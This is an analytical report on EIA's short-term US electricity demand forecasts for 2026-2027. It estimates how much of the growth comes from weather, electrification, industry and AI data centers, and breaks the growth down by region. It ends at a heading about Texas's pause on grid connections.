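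In the foreword to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026*, the agency's administrator, Tristan Abbey, describes it as a tool for "alternative futures analysis, not a set of predictions". The outlook has 11 scenarios. In one pair, the economy grows by 2.2% or 1.2% a year through 2050, compared with 1.7% in the baseline. EIA used to call the baseline the Reference case. It now calls it the Counterfactual Baseline and warns readers not to treat it as the most likely scenario.

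The two publications also treat policy differently. Most of the long-term scenarios assume that the laws and regulations in force in December 2025 will stay the same for 25 years. Nobody expects that to happen, but the assumption makes it easier to isolate the effect of changing one other assumption. In the STEO, EIA tries to predict what will happen, so it can change the forecast within days of a governor's announcement.

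The two models also add new power plants differently. The STEO relies mainly on plants that companies have reported. Companies haven't yet planned most of the plants that will open in the 2040s, so the long-term model needs another method. EIA's *Electricity Market Module* (2025) explains that the model estimates what electricity producers will do given demand, fuel prices and the state of the economy.

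The long-term scenarios can't supply the range that the STEO lacks, because their high and low cases show the effects of different assumptions over decades. EIA did not design them to show how far consumption in 2027 might be from 4,370 billion kWh.

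## Separating weather, electrification and industry from data center growth

Air conditioning, electric cars and factories account for some of the 90 billion kWh that EIA expects the country to add to its electricity use in 2026, although data centers are the usual explanation. The effect of weather is the easiest to estimate, because EIA publishes both monthly electricity sales and degree days, and the effect of heat pumps is the hardest.

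### The hot summer of 2026

Cooling degree days rise much faster than the temperature because they count only the degrees above 65°F. A day that averages 80°F has 50% more of them than a day that averages 75°F. Electricity use rises by far less, since most of it doesn't depend on the weather. According to EIA, Maryland had 72% more cooling degree days in August 2026 than a year earlier, but electricity sales there rose by only 12.8%.

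Maryland was an extreme case, but 45 states and the District of Columbia had more cooling degree days that August than a year earlier. National electricity sales to homes rose 7.9% and sales to commercial customers rose 5.1%, while sales to industry fell 1.5%. Heat would produce this pattern, because air conditioning is a large part of a home's summer electricity use and a small part of a factory's.

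EIA estimated in October that consumption in the third quarter as a whole was 4% higher than a year earlier, with increases of 6% for homes and 5% for commercial customers. Based on sales in the third quarter of 2025, those percentages come to about 27 billion kWh for homes and 21 billion for commercial customers, which together are more than half of the increase forecast for the entire year. In the first half of 2026, total sales rose by only 24 billion kWh, and sales to homes fell by 4 billion.

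The 6% figure for homes may be too high. EIA's year-to-date totals imply that electricity sales to homes in July and August together were 4.4% above the same months of 2025. For the quarter to reach 6%, September sales would have to be at least 8% higher than a year earlier, but EIA's September edition forecast only 3% more cooling degree days for that month. Billing lags would raise September sales somewhat by moving some late-August use into that month.

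### How much of the growth is weather

Sales in mild months roughly measure how much electricity customers use regardless of weather. In April and November 2025, monthly sales averaged 99 billion kWh for homes and 114 billion kWh for commercial customers. The estimate below treats sales above those levels as cooling in June through September, and as heating in January, February, March and December. It assumes that cooling and heating use change in proportion to the degree days in EIA's November edition, and that industrial use doesn't respond to weather.

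| Billion kWh | Use in 2025 | Change in 2026 | Change in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 281 | +29 | −18 |
| Heating | 142 | −11 | +7 |
| Net effect of weather | | +18 | −11 |

On these assumptions, extra cooling accounts for 29 of the 90 billion kWh, or about a third. Milder weather in the heating months offsets 11 billion kWh of that, so weather overall accounts for about a fifth of the growth. Subtracting only the extra cooling would underestimate how much demand grew for other reasons.

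The method is crude. Homes use more electricity in winter partly because the evenings are dark, so the heating figure is too high. Data centers that opened during 2025 also raised commercial sales in November relative to April, which distorts the baseline slightly.

Third-quarter sales can be used to check the cooling estimate. Suppose that, without the heat, sales to homes would have been flat and commercial sales would have kept growing at their first-half rate of 3.3%. The heat then accounts for all 27 billion kWh of the increase in sales to homes and 7 billion of the commercial increase, or 34 billion in total. If sales to homes would have grown by 1% without the heat, the total is closer to 30 billion.

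EIA's forecast from before the summer also suggests that heat had a large effect. In May, EIA expected residential sales to grow by about 0.5% in 2026, or 8 billion kWh, according to Facilities Dive, a trade publication for building managers. The November forecast implies growth of nearly 30 billion kWh. Revised data may account for some of the difference, but the summer heat is the obvious reason for most of it. An estimate of 25 to 35 billion kWh for the effect of heat seems reasonable, with the upper half of that range a little more likely if the third-quarter estimates hold up.

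About half of this comes from above-normal heat, and the rest from a return to normal after an unusually cool 2025. Cooling degree days fell by 5.8% that year, so even an average summer in 2026 would have looked hot by comparison. In September, EIA put the summer's cooling degree days at 5% above the 10-year average, which corresponds to roughly 15 billion kWh of extra electricity use for cooling.

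EIA's totals show growth slowing from 90 billion kWh in 2026 to 64 billion in 2027. Without the estimated weather effects, the increases are about 72 billion and 75 billion, or 1.7% in both years, so the apparent slowdown could be entirely due to weather. However, the weather estimate for either year could easily be off by 10 billion kWh, enough to turn steady growth into a modest slowdown or acceleration.

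EconoTimes' *US natural gas power generation hits summer record, EIA says* (2026) reported on December 3 that EIA's review of the summer cited heat and growing commercial demand, the same two causes the agency gave in November.

### Electric vehicles

Press reports usually attribute growth in demand to data centers and electrification, and EIA has done so too. The American Public Power Association, which represents utilities owned by cities and other public bodies, summarized a 2025 edition of EIA's forecast and listed "increased electrification" with data centers and manufacturing as causes of rising demand. The association gave no amount for any of the three.

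For cars, EIA does publish an amount. Its annual estimates appear in a post on the Motley Fool's investment forum by Pete, in *US electricity consumption by EVs*, and cover battery-only cars and plug-in hybrids:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by light-duty electric vehicles (billion kWh) | 13.2 | 17.8 | 23.5 |
| Increase on the year before (billion kWh) | | 4.6 | 5.7 |

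(The same series has only 5.3 billion kWh for 2022. Use could hardly have more than doubled in one year, so a change in method or data probably explains most of the jump to 2023, and the table leaves that increase out.)

If electric vehicles used about 6 billion kWh more in 2026, they would account for 7% of the national increase. Their share was similar, at about 5%, from 2023 to 2025, a longer period and so a fairer test of why demand has been climbing for years. Over that period, their electricity use rose by 10 billion kWh, while total electricity sales rose by 184 billion.

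Growth in 2026 may well be less than 6 billion kWh. The federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers has ended, and electric vehicles made up 7% of light-duty sales in the second quarter of 2026, according to EIA's Skelton and Dwyer. If Americans buy 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, 1.1 million of them would be electric at that share. At 3,500 kWh each, enough to drive about 12,000 miles, they would add 4 billion kWh in their first full year on the road. The figures for total sales and electricity use per vehicle are round-number assumptions, and the calculation ignores older electric cars that owners scrap.

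EIA's estimate of electricity use by electric vehicles, which it calls experimental, leaves out buses, heavier trucks and vehicles such as forklifts. It covers electricity used "to operate and move the vehicle", which may exclude charging losses. Even if including these omissions raised the increase by half, it would be about 9 billion kWh a year, a tenth of the national increase.

The transportation category in the sales data can't replace this estimate because it mostly covers electricity sold to railways. Sales in that category fell by 3% in the first half of 2026.

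Electric cars could still matter a lot in some regions. EIA estimated that the Pacific coast states accounted for 40% of the electricity used by electric cars nationally in 2023. A utility in California might reasonably consider them a main cause of its demand growth, unlike a utility in Ohio.

### Heat pumps

EIA's monthly data doesn't separately report the electricity used by heat pumps, which heat a building by moving warmth in from outside. A utility knows how much electricity a home used, but usually not which appliance used it. It is still possible to calculate an upper limit on heat pump electricity use from winter electricity sales.

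In 2025, homes used about 121 billion kWh more in the four winter months than they would have if their use had stayed at the April and November level. This is the residential part of the heating figure in the weather estimate, and it should include all electric home heating except some use in spring and fall. According to EIA, around half of households heat mainly with natural gas or propane, and 3% with heating oil. Most of the remaining 47% or so presumably use electricity.

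If 1% of households switched from fuel to electric heat in a single year, that would be fast. If each used as much electricity for heating as the average electrically heated home does now, they would add about 2.6 billion kWh. Homes that burn fuel tend to be in colder places, so a cautious estimate would double this to about 5 billion kWh.

The actual effect of heat pumps is probably smaller, and could be negative in some areas. Many buyers already heat with electric resistance heaters, which use two or three times as much electricity for the same warmth, so replacing them lowers consumption.

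Together, electric cars and heat pumps in homes might add about 10 billion kWh in 2026, roughly a ninth of the total increase, or a seventh of the increase without weather. Shops, offices and factories are also electrifying to some extent, but EIA's sales data doesn't show how much this adds. Electrification contributes to growth, but the official numbers don't support treating it as equal to data centers, the way much of the coverage does. It would need to be several times larger to match even the weather-adjusted rise in commercial sales.

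### Why sales to homes can fall while homes electrify

Electricity sales to homes fell in the first half of 2026, and EIA expects them to fall again in 2027. These declines are only weak evidence against electrification. Most electric-car drivers charge at home and most heat pumps are in houses, but several other things also lower home sales.

Weather is the largest of these factors. The method used above implies that in 2027 a milder summer will cut electricity use for home cooling by 12 billion kWh and a colder winter will add 6 billion kWh for heating. The net drop of 6 billion kWh would be enough to offset a year's growth in electricity use by electric cars.

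Rooftop solar could also hide growth in household electricity use, because a household that uses power from its own panels buys less from the utility. If homes account for two-thirds of the 12 billion kWh that EIA expected small-scale solar to add in 2026, they would buy up to 8 billion kWh less. If a family bought an electric car and solar panels in the same year, the sales data might not show any increase in its electricity use.

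Efficiency also lowers electricity demand. New air conditioners and refrigerators use less electricity than the ones they replace, although EIA's sales figures can't show by how much. Population growth raises demand by adding customers.

This reply to the objection weakens the case that electrification explains the record totals. If solar panels and efficient appliances cancel out the electricity that new electric cars and heat pumps use, then electrification is keeping sales to homes from falling faster rather than raising them by much.

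### Industry

Industrial customers add little to forecast demand growth in 2026 but a great deal in 2027. Enerdata, an energy research company, summarizes EIA's October forecast in *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year in 2026* (2026), which gives industrial growth of 0.7% in 2025, 1.2% in 2026 and 2.7% in 2027. Growth of 2.7% on the November forecast's industrial total for 2026 would add 29 billion kWh in 2027.

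An increase that large would be unusual. Industrial sales rose by a total of 66 billion kWh in the nine years from 2016 to 2025. The only larger one-year increase in that period was 42 billion kWh in 2021, when factories were recovering from the pandemic. The next largest was 25 billion kWh, in 2024.

EIA named no industries in connection with the 2.7% on its October electricity page. In September, it attributed record sales to "data center development and increased manufacturing activity" without saying what the manufacturers make. *EIA, IEA Demand Forecasts*, from ENGIE Resources, which sells electricity to businesses, mentions semiconductor and battery plants. But it is a secondhand summary of an older forecast, from 2025, so it can't establish which industries EIA had in mind for 2027.

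Ordinary growth in factory output doesn't seem to explain the forecast growth in industrial electricity use. In the November edition, industrial production grows by 1.5% in 2026 and 1.1% in 2027, while growth in industrial electricity use more than doubles in 2027. The new demand may come from a few plants that use a lot of electricity relative to their output. EIA's industrial equation gives more weight to industries like these, and their growth could be hard to see in total production.

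Another possibility is that some of the new industrial customers are very large data centers, which some utilities classify as industrial because of their size. EIA's sector totals can't distinguish between these explanations, so it would be wrong to subtract all 29 billion kWh from the growth that data centers might account for.

Recent industrial electricity sales show little sign of a surge. They were 0.8% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, then declined in August. Industry's 2027 forecast depends more than those of the other two main sectors on things that haven't happened yet, such as the opening of new plants. If those plants open late, much of the growth forecast for 2027 will move into 2028.

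### Dividing the growth by sector

In September, EIA attributed 63% of the 2026 increase in electricity sales to commercial customers and 22% to industry. That leaves 15%, nearly all of it for homes and the rest for transportation. For 2027, it attributed 56% of the increase to commercial customers and 36% to industry, leaving 8% for homes and transportation.

Dividing the November increase among sectors takes more care. 吳 reports the 2026 forecast for each sector, and subtracting the 2025 sales in EIA's August release gives increases of 31 billion kWh for homes, 64 billion for commercial customers and 19 billion for industry. These total 114 billion kWh, more than the national increase of 90 billion, because the August release predates the upward revision to 2025.

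EIA's October 23 release shows roughly where that revision fell. Its percentage changes from August 2025 to August 2026 imply that EIA had raised the August 2025 figures by about 0.1% for homes, 0.7% for commercial customers and 0.6% for industry. Dividing the full 21 billion kWh revision in the same way adds 2 billion to home sales in 2025, 12 billion to commercial sales and 7 billion to industrial sales. The November column for 2026 uses those adjusted figures. For 2027, it applies the October growth rates to commercial and industrial sales, leaves direct use and transportation unchanged, and assigns the remainder to homes.

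| Increase (billion kWh) | 2026, September edition | 2026, November edition (estimate) | 2027, September edition | 2027, November edition (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential | 11 | 29 | 6 | −8 |
| Commercial | 49 | 52 | 43 | 44 |
| Industrial | 17 | 12 | 27 | 29 |
| Direct use and transportation | | −2 | | 0 |
| Total | 77 | 90 | 76 | 64 |

(The September columns cover sales only, and the small transportation change is in the residential row. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

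The residential figure for 2026 is the least reliable. To reach it, sales to homes from September through December would have to be 4.5% higher than in the same months of 2025, even though EIA assumes a warm end to the year. EIA may also have raised its figures for earlier months, which would make the required increase smaller.

Commercial growth is steadier. Excluding estimated weather effects, it is about 44 billion kWh in 2026 and 49 billion kWh in 2027. These figures cover all commercial customers, including data centers.

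## Estimating how much of the growth comes from AI data centers

The claim that AI data centers are driving US electricity demand depends on commercial customers accounting for most of the growth, data centers for most of the commercial growth, and AI for most of the data center growth.

EIA's forecast supports the claim about commercial customers. EIA expects US electricity use to grow by 90 billion kWh in 2026, and commercial customers account for about 52 billion of that. Excluding the estimated effect of weather, they account for about 44 billion of the 72 billion kWh of growth. Both shares are close to three-fifths. EIA has no measured figures for data centers alone, which are needed to test the claims about data centers and AI.

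### What EIA has begun to measure

EIA's commercial sales figures combine data centers with offices, shops and, according to Facilities Dive, bitcoin miners. EIA says no source comprehensively measures data centers' energy use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

EIA has started to collect the missing data. In March, it launched three voluntary pilot surveys, in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies that run data centers there and planned to ask each about at least one site, including its electricity use, servers and cooling. In April, EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the pilot data would not be official statistics (EIA, 2026). It expected to finish a second round, in at least three more states, by September 30. In late November, Voltgrid News found no published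 results.

On November 27, EIA proposed a national survey, Form EIA-872, of data centers whose computing equipment has a design capacity of at least one megawatt. It expects 1,400 respondents and is taking comments until January 26, 2027. The agency had told Warren that it planned a mandatory survey, but Voltgrid News could not confirm from the proposal that companies would have to answer. EIA would run the survey in 2027 to collect data for 2026. The first measured national total would probably arrive too late to help anyone who has to use the November forecast.

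Congress may add a second source. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that a bill passed on December 1 requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of utilities. The survey could then show how many data centers utilities classify as industrial, depending on how the new questions are worded.

### EIA's estimate for servers

EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) gives a modeled estimate that servers used 7% of commercial electricity in 2025. That is roughly 105 billion kWh, based on commercial sales of about 1,500 billion kWh.

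The estimate comes from the long-term model behind the Annual Energy Outlook, and EIA hasn't documented it as an input to the monthly forecast. The model tracks how many servers are installed and how much power they draw, both in standalone data centers and in server rooms inside other buildings. EIA counts the cooling for those servers separately, with other air conditioning and ventilation in commercial buildings.

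Until this year, EIA's model reported servers together with desktop and laptop computers. BIC Magazine's *Electricity use for commercial computing could surpass space cooling, ventilation* reprints the older estimate that all computing used 8% of commercial electricity in 2024. Comparing that 8% with the newer 7% could wrongly suggest that data centers had shrunk.

EIA's server figure of 105 billion kWh is less than half of the 234 billion kWh implied by the best-known independent estimate for 2025, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Most of the difference arises because EIA's figure covers only servers. In the laboratory's figures for 2024, cooling and power losses took 31% of data center electricity and networking equipment took 4.5%. Applied to 2025, those shares come to about 83 billion kWh. That leaves a gap of at most 46 billion kWh, some of which is data storage equipment.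 A gap of that size would still equal half of the national growth forecast for 2026.

The laboratory and EIA disagree much more about the future. The laboratory's central case implies that servers alone will use about 425 billion kWh in 2030, while EIA's long-term baseline projects that they will use 446 billion kWh in 2050.

### Counting chips and servers

The Berkeley laboratory, which operates under contract to the Department of Energy, works from the equipment inside data centers. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, start with the number of machines in service:

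$$B_t = B_{t-1} + S_t - S_{t-L}$$

Here $B_t$ is the number of servers of one type in year $t$, $S_t$ is the number shipped that year, and $L$ is the number of years a server lasts, which is five for servers with AI chips. The last term removes servers that have reached the end of their life. The shipment figures come from the market research firms IDC and Omdia.

The next step is the average power that each server draws:

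$$P = U P_{op} + (1-U) P_{idle}$$

$U$ is the server's average utilization, $P_{op}$ is its power when working and $P_{idle}$ is its power when waiting. Multiplying by the number of servers and the hours in a year, and adding up all the types of equipment, gives the electricity that the computing equipment uses. A final multiplier, power usage effectiveness (PUE), adds cooling and losses:

$$E_t = \text{PUE}_t \times 8760 \times \sum_i B_{i,t} P_{i,t}$$

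Suppose an AI server has a rated power of 10 kilowatts and draws 7.5 when working (both numbers are invented). Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, and that servers answering users' requests will reach only about 20% utilization by 2030, because companies install enough of them for the busiest hours. The average draw is then 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.1 kilowatts, and slightly more than half of it is idle power. With a PUE of 1.14, typical for AI sites, the server uses about 31,000 kWh a year, about as much as three average households.

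If utilization and idle power were both 30% instead, the same server would use 40% more electricity. Nobody outside the companies knows which assumptions are closer to the truth. In their previous report, from 2024, the laboratory's researchers assumed 40% utilization for this kind of work, but lowered the figure after people in the industry said it was too high.

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 billion kWh in 2024, or 4.7% of national consumption. They estimate that use grows by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which works out to about 234 and 302 billion kWh. In their central case, use reaches 649 billion kWh in 2030, within a range of 521 to 843 billion.

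The data ran only through November 2025, so the 2026 figure is a forecast. Some of the model's assumptions could make the near-term figures too high. The model treats all custom AI chips designed by companies such as Google and Amazon as going to US data centers, although some run abroad. It also leaves out limits on grid power, so it could count servers as running when a company has bought them but is still waiting for a grid connection.

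The International Energy Agency (IEA) also counts servers. Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 billion kWh in 2025 and will use about 950 billion in 2030. IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes about half of the 2% growth in US electricity demand in 2025 to data centers. That would be about 41 billion kWh, close to the 42 billion that the Berkeley figures give for the same year.

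The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups use shipment data from Omdia. Their forecasts also diverge in later years. The Berkeley central case has US data centers adding 415 billion kWh from 2025 to 2030, while the IEA expects the whole world to add 465 billion. Both can be right only if almost all new data center demand is in the United States.

### Tracking construction sites

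Another approach is to combine satellite images with permits and company statements to estimate how much power each large data center can supply to its computers, and when. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a ranking based on such estimates, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. It lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating site, with an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment.

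The IEA found through its own satellite tracking that the capacity of data centers designed specifically for AI had more than tripled in 18 months.

Site tracking is the best of these methods for checking whether announced projects exist, and it isolates AI better than sales data can. But it provides little information about smaller or older data centers, and it measures capacity rather than use. If Colossus 2 ran at full power all year, it would use about 9 billion kWh, including cooling, which is a tenth of the national growth forecast for 2026. Its actual use depends on how many servers xAI has installed and how heavily they are used, which satellite images can't show.

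### Comparing states

The third method uses EIA's sales data. If commercial sales grow much faster in states with many new data centers than in other states, the difference is a rough estimate of what data centers added.

EIA published a similar comparison in June 2024. From 2019 to 2023, commercial electricity sales rose by 42 billion kWh (10%) in the ten states where they grew fastest and fell by 28 billion kWh (3%) in the other forty. If sales in the ten states would otherwise have fallen by 3% too, additional demand raised sales there by about 55 billion kWh in four years. Virginia and Texas, both major data center states, had the largest increases.

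Choosing the ten fastest-growing states guarantees that they grew faster than the rest, whatever the cause. It would be better to choose states by their data center capacity at the start of the period. Even then, a hot summer or population growth in those states could produce the same gap, and a state's commercial sales figures don't distinguish AI data centers from bitcoin mines. Most of the 2019–2023 period also came before the rush to build AI data centers, so the comparison is mainly evidence about ordinary computing and cryptocurrency.

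| Method | What it estimates | How it separates AI | Cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA server model | Electricity used by servers, without cooling | The 7% covers all servers together | No separate figure |
| Smith and colleagues | Electricity used by all data center equipment and cooling | By type of server | Excluded |
| IEA server model | The same, worldwide and by region | By type of server or data center | Probably outside, since the model counts servers |
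| Site tracking by Epoch AI and the IEA | Capacity of large sites | By the purpose of the site | Outside the AI totals |
| Comparison of states | Extra commercial sales | Not at all | Included |

"AI" in these estimates means hardware designed for AI. A company can use the same chips to choose advertisements or run scientific simulations, and it can run small AI models on ordinary servers.

### Data centers' share of commercial growth

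Of the estimates here, only Berkeley's include a US figure for each year, so they are the natural ones to compare with EIA's forecast.

| Increase on the year before (billion kWh) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US data centers, from Smith and colleagues | 42 | 68 | about 70 |
| All commercial sales, from EIA | 42 to 54 | 52 | 44 |
| National consumption, from EIA | 105 | 90 | 64 |

(The 2027 data center figure is an interpolation between the estimates for 2026 and 2028. The lower commercial figure for 2025 uses the 2.9% growth that Enerdata reports from October's edition, and the higher one adds a likely share of November's revision.)

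Data centers could account for nearly all of the growth in commercial electricity use in 2025. Their growth would exceed total commercial growth in 2026 and total US growth in 2027. That is possible only if other customers are using less electricity, or if much of the data center growth is outside commercial sales.

Efficient lighting and half-empty offices are reducing commercial electricity use outside data centers. Commercial use fell 3% in forty states between 2019 and 2023, which amounts to about 7 billion kWh a year. Some data center demand is also counted in industrial sales or on-site generation, but EIA expected industrial sales to grow slowly in 2026 and on-site generation to barely grow, so they can't account for much of the missing data center demand.

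Sales data for early 2026 also point to lower growth. Commercial sales in the first half of the year were about 24 billion kWh higher than a year earlier. At the Berkeley rate, data centers alone should have added about 34 billion kWh. Later revisions may close part of that gap, since EIA has already raised its 2025 figures. The more likely explanation for the rest is that servers are starting up later than the shipment model assumes, or that fewer of them are in the United States.

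A reasonable range for data center growth in 2026 is therefore 40 to 68 billion kWh. The low end is slightly less than the total weather-adjusted growth in commercial sales, and the high end is the Berkeley figure. Across this range, data centers account for most of the commercial growth. This would be wrong only if offices, shops and hospitals had also started using much more electricity for reasons other than heat, and there is no sign of this in the sales data or EIA's explanations.

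Data centers' share of national growth is harder to estimate because it depends on the forecast for everything else. EIA's total for 2026 gives a share of between 44% and 76%. IEA projects that data centers will account for almost half of US demand growth to 2030. Smith and colleagues have the highest data center forecast of the three but the lowest share, 33% of the growth from 2024 to 2030. They compare their figures with a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the grid. The comparison implies that use outside data centers will grow by 926 billion kWh in six years, or about 154 billion a year, far more than the growth EIA expects for all uses combined. A percentage from one of these sources therefore shouldn't be applied to a total from another.

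### AI's share of data center growth

The IEA's worldwide figures are enough to work out how much of the recent growth was AI. Slides for IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) show electricity use by AI-optimized data centers tripling between 2025 and 2030 and conventional use rising by 40%. If AI used $A$ billion kWh in 2025 and everything else used the remaining $485 - A$, then:

$$3A + 1.4(485 - A) = 950$$

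This gives $A$ as about 169 billion kWh, or 35% of data center electricity in 2025. The IEA also reports that AI-focused use grew by 50% that year, so it must have been about 113 billion kWh in 2024. The increase of 56 billion is 80% of the 70 billion that all data centers added. The chart's labels are rounded, and the IEA writes elsewhere that AI use will "more than" triple, which would lower the result, so a range of 70% to 80% is safer.

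AI's share of the growth in the United States is probably at least as high. Smith and colleagues expect the number of conventional servers to rise only from about 27 million in 2024 to 30 million in 2030, while AI servers reach nearly 19 million and use 84% of all server electricity. As far as the hardware goes, the claim about AI is the best supported of the three, although it depends on shipment data rather than metered electricity use.

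Cryptocurrency mining affects EIA's commercial total but not these shares, because the shipment estimates exclude it or very likely do. Miners can expand or shut down within months as the price of bitcoin changes, so they could raise or lower growth in the commercial total by a few billion kWh without showing up in any of the estimates above.

Taking 70% to 80% of the range for data centers gives 28 to 54 billion kWh for AI in 2026, or 31% to 60% of the national increase. "Driven by AI data centers" is therefore a defensible description of the trend, since no other lasting cause is nearly as large. It is less complete for 2026 alone, because weather added an estimated 18 billion kWh, between a third and two-thirds as much as AI.

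### What the 2027 forecast would require

The 2.8% commercial growth that Enerdata reports from EIA's October forecast for 2027 comes to about 44 billion kWh. Suppose that all of it came from data centers:

$$\frac{44 \text{ billion kWh}}{8.76 \text{ billion kWh per gigawatt}} \approx 5 \text{ gigawatts}$$

Operators request grid connections much larger than their data centers' average use, because the sites need spare equipment and fill up with servers gradually. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about 50% of their connection capacity on average, though they note that the evidence is thin. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt increase in average use would require about 10 gigawatts of new connections. If AI accounted for three-quarters of the growth, AI sites would need about 7.5 gigawatts of that.

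Construction reports give the number of sites more often than a reliable total in gigawatts. IEA counted 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States. If these accounted for the entire 10 gigawatts, each would need a connection of about 480 megawatts, roughly half the size of Colossus 2. That is well within what companies are building, and the estimate leaves out every smaller data center. However, a site under construction in 2026 may not open until 2028, and one that opens in October 2027 would add only a quarter of a year's use to the 2027 total.

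Chip supply would probably also allow the 5 gigawatts of extra use in the example. Analysts cited by IEA estimate that a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips limits worldwide production to about 25 gigawatts of AI-ready servers a year through 2027. Servers would draw an average of about 4.4 of the 5 gigawatts, and cooling would use the rest. If servers average 40% of their rated power, that takes 11 gigawatts of new servers, or 44% of the most the world can produce in a year. The United States probably gets at least that share, although some of the new servers will replace old ones.

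EIA's 2.8% therefore seems to be within the physical limits, and it may be low. The Berkeley central case would require an average of 17.4 gigawatts of new connections a year through 2030, about 1.7 times the amount in the example. EIA's May forecast was closer to the Berkeley case. At that time, EIA expected commercial sales to grow by 5.3% in 2027, according to Facilities Dive. That increase of 81 billion kWh would require about 18 gigawatts of connections.

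### How chip sales can double while demand barely grows

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. This is compatible with a forecast that national electricity use will rise by 1.5% in 2027, because Epoch AI's figure measures the computing power of newly sold chips, not total electricity use.

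| | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold, worldwide | 150% |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centers, worldwide (2025) | 50% |
| Electricity used by all US data centers (2025) | 22% |
| Electricity used in the United States (2027 forecast) | 1.5% |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from better chips. A new chip does far more calculations per kWh than an old one, so computing power can grow much faster than its electricity use. Dividing 2.5 by 1.5 suggests that the computing power available per kWh rose by about two-thirds in a year. This figure is rough because some chips had not yet been installed and companies don't run them all equally hard.

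The large stock of older chips explains less than one might expect of the gap between growth in chip sales and growth in electricity use. When sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the newest chips soon make up most of the stock, and the total stock grows about as fast as sales. A delay between sale and installation postpones the growth by some months but doesn't slow it.

Software has improved even faster than chips. The electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. Total electricity use hasn't fallen, because people use AI far more and newer uses, such as video generation and long tasks by AI agents, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple text answer.

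The rest of the difference comes from AI's small starting share of national electricity consumption. If AI used 35% of data center electricity in the United States in 2025, as it did worldwide, it used about 82 billion kWh, or 2% of national consumption. Growth of 50% in that use would raise the national total by 1%. The other 98% includes homes, factories and ordinary offices, where underlying demand is growing slowly or not at all.

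National growth can't stay slow for long if AI's electricity use keeps growing by 50% a year. At that rate, AI would add 41 billion kWh in 2026 and 61 billion in 2027, nearly all of the 64 billion that EIA forecasts for the whole country in 2027. In 2028 it would add 92 billion, more than the national increase in 2026. EIA's forecast for 2027 therefore implies either that AI's electricity use will grow more slowly than it did in 2025 or that other demand will hardly grow. The memory shortage could slow AI's growth for most of the period that the November forecast covers, because IEA expects the shortage to last at least until late 2027.

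## Locating the growth by region and allowing for the pause in Texas

Texas and the states around it account for more of the forecast growth in commercial electricity sales than any other part of the country. That growth depends heavily on new data centers connecting to the Texas grid, and in August 2026 the state's governor stopped new connections.

### Commercial sales by region

The figures below are in billion kWh, by census division. They come from EIA's August edition, which predates most of a large cut to the forecast for Texas.

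| Census division | 2025 sales | Increase in 2026 | Increase in 2027 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West South Central | 237.3 | 16.5 | 33.0 | 20.9% |
| South Atlantic | 365.4 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 5.2% |
| East North Central | 190.9 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 9.0% |
| Mountain | 114.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 | 8.0% |
| Middle Atlantic | 148.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 4.9% |
| West North Central | 114.5 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 6.0% |
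| Pacific, without Alaska and Hawaii | 172.7 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.5% |
| New England, East South Central, Alaska and Hawaii | 149.8 | 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.1% |
| United States | 1,493.5 | 51.7 | 63.4 | 7.7% |

West South Central (Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana) had 16% of the country's commercial sales in 2025 but accounts for 43% of the growth forecast for the next two years. Commercial sales in New England and East South Central (Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi) hardly change in the forecast.

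In September, EIA cut its forecast of 2027 electricity sales in West South Central. Its forecast of national growth in commercial sales that year fell from 63 to 43 billion kWh. If the whole drop was in West South Central, commercial sales there would grow by about 13 billion kWh in 2027 instead of 33 billion. That would still be the largest increase of any division, and about 30% of the national increase. The national figures estimated for November are close to September's, so the regional shares have probably not changed much.

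PJM's share is harder to find, because the four divisions it reaches into also include places such as New York City, Atlanta and Miami. EIA does forecast PJM's load separately:

| Load, August edition (billion kWh) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 860.9 | 901.6 | 953.0 | 10.7% |
| ERCOT | 487.1 | 498.1 | 526.1 | 8.0% |
| All regions except Alaska and Hawaii | 4,229 | 4,323 | 4,459 | 5.4% |

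By this measure, PJM has the most growth, at 92 billion kWh, compared with 39 billion kWh for ERCOT. Together they account for about a third of US load and 57% of its growth.

The two tables don't fit together well. Sales to all customers in the four divisions that PJM touches rise by only 61 billion kWh over the two years, although PJM covers just part of them. In the first half of 2026, most of which EIA had already measured, PJM's load rose by 11 billion kWh and sales in the four divisions rose by 12 billion, so the disagreement is in the forecast. Either EIA's load forecast for PJM is too high or its sales forecast for the surrounding states is too low, and EIA hasn't explained the difference. A regional share is therefore ambiguous unless the writer says whether it refers to sales, load or generation. In September, EIA attributed nearly 40% of the growth in sales for 2027 to West South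 Central, and nearly 45% of the growth in generation over the forecast period to PJM.

### What Texas stopped

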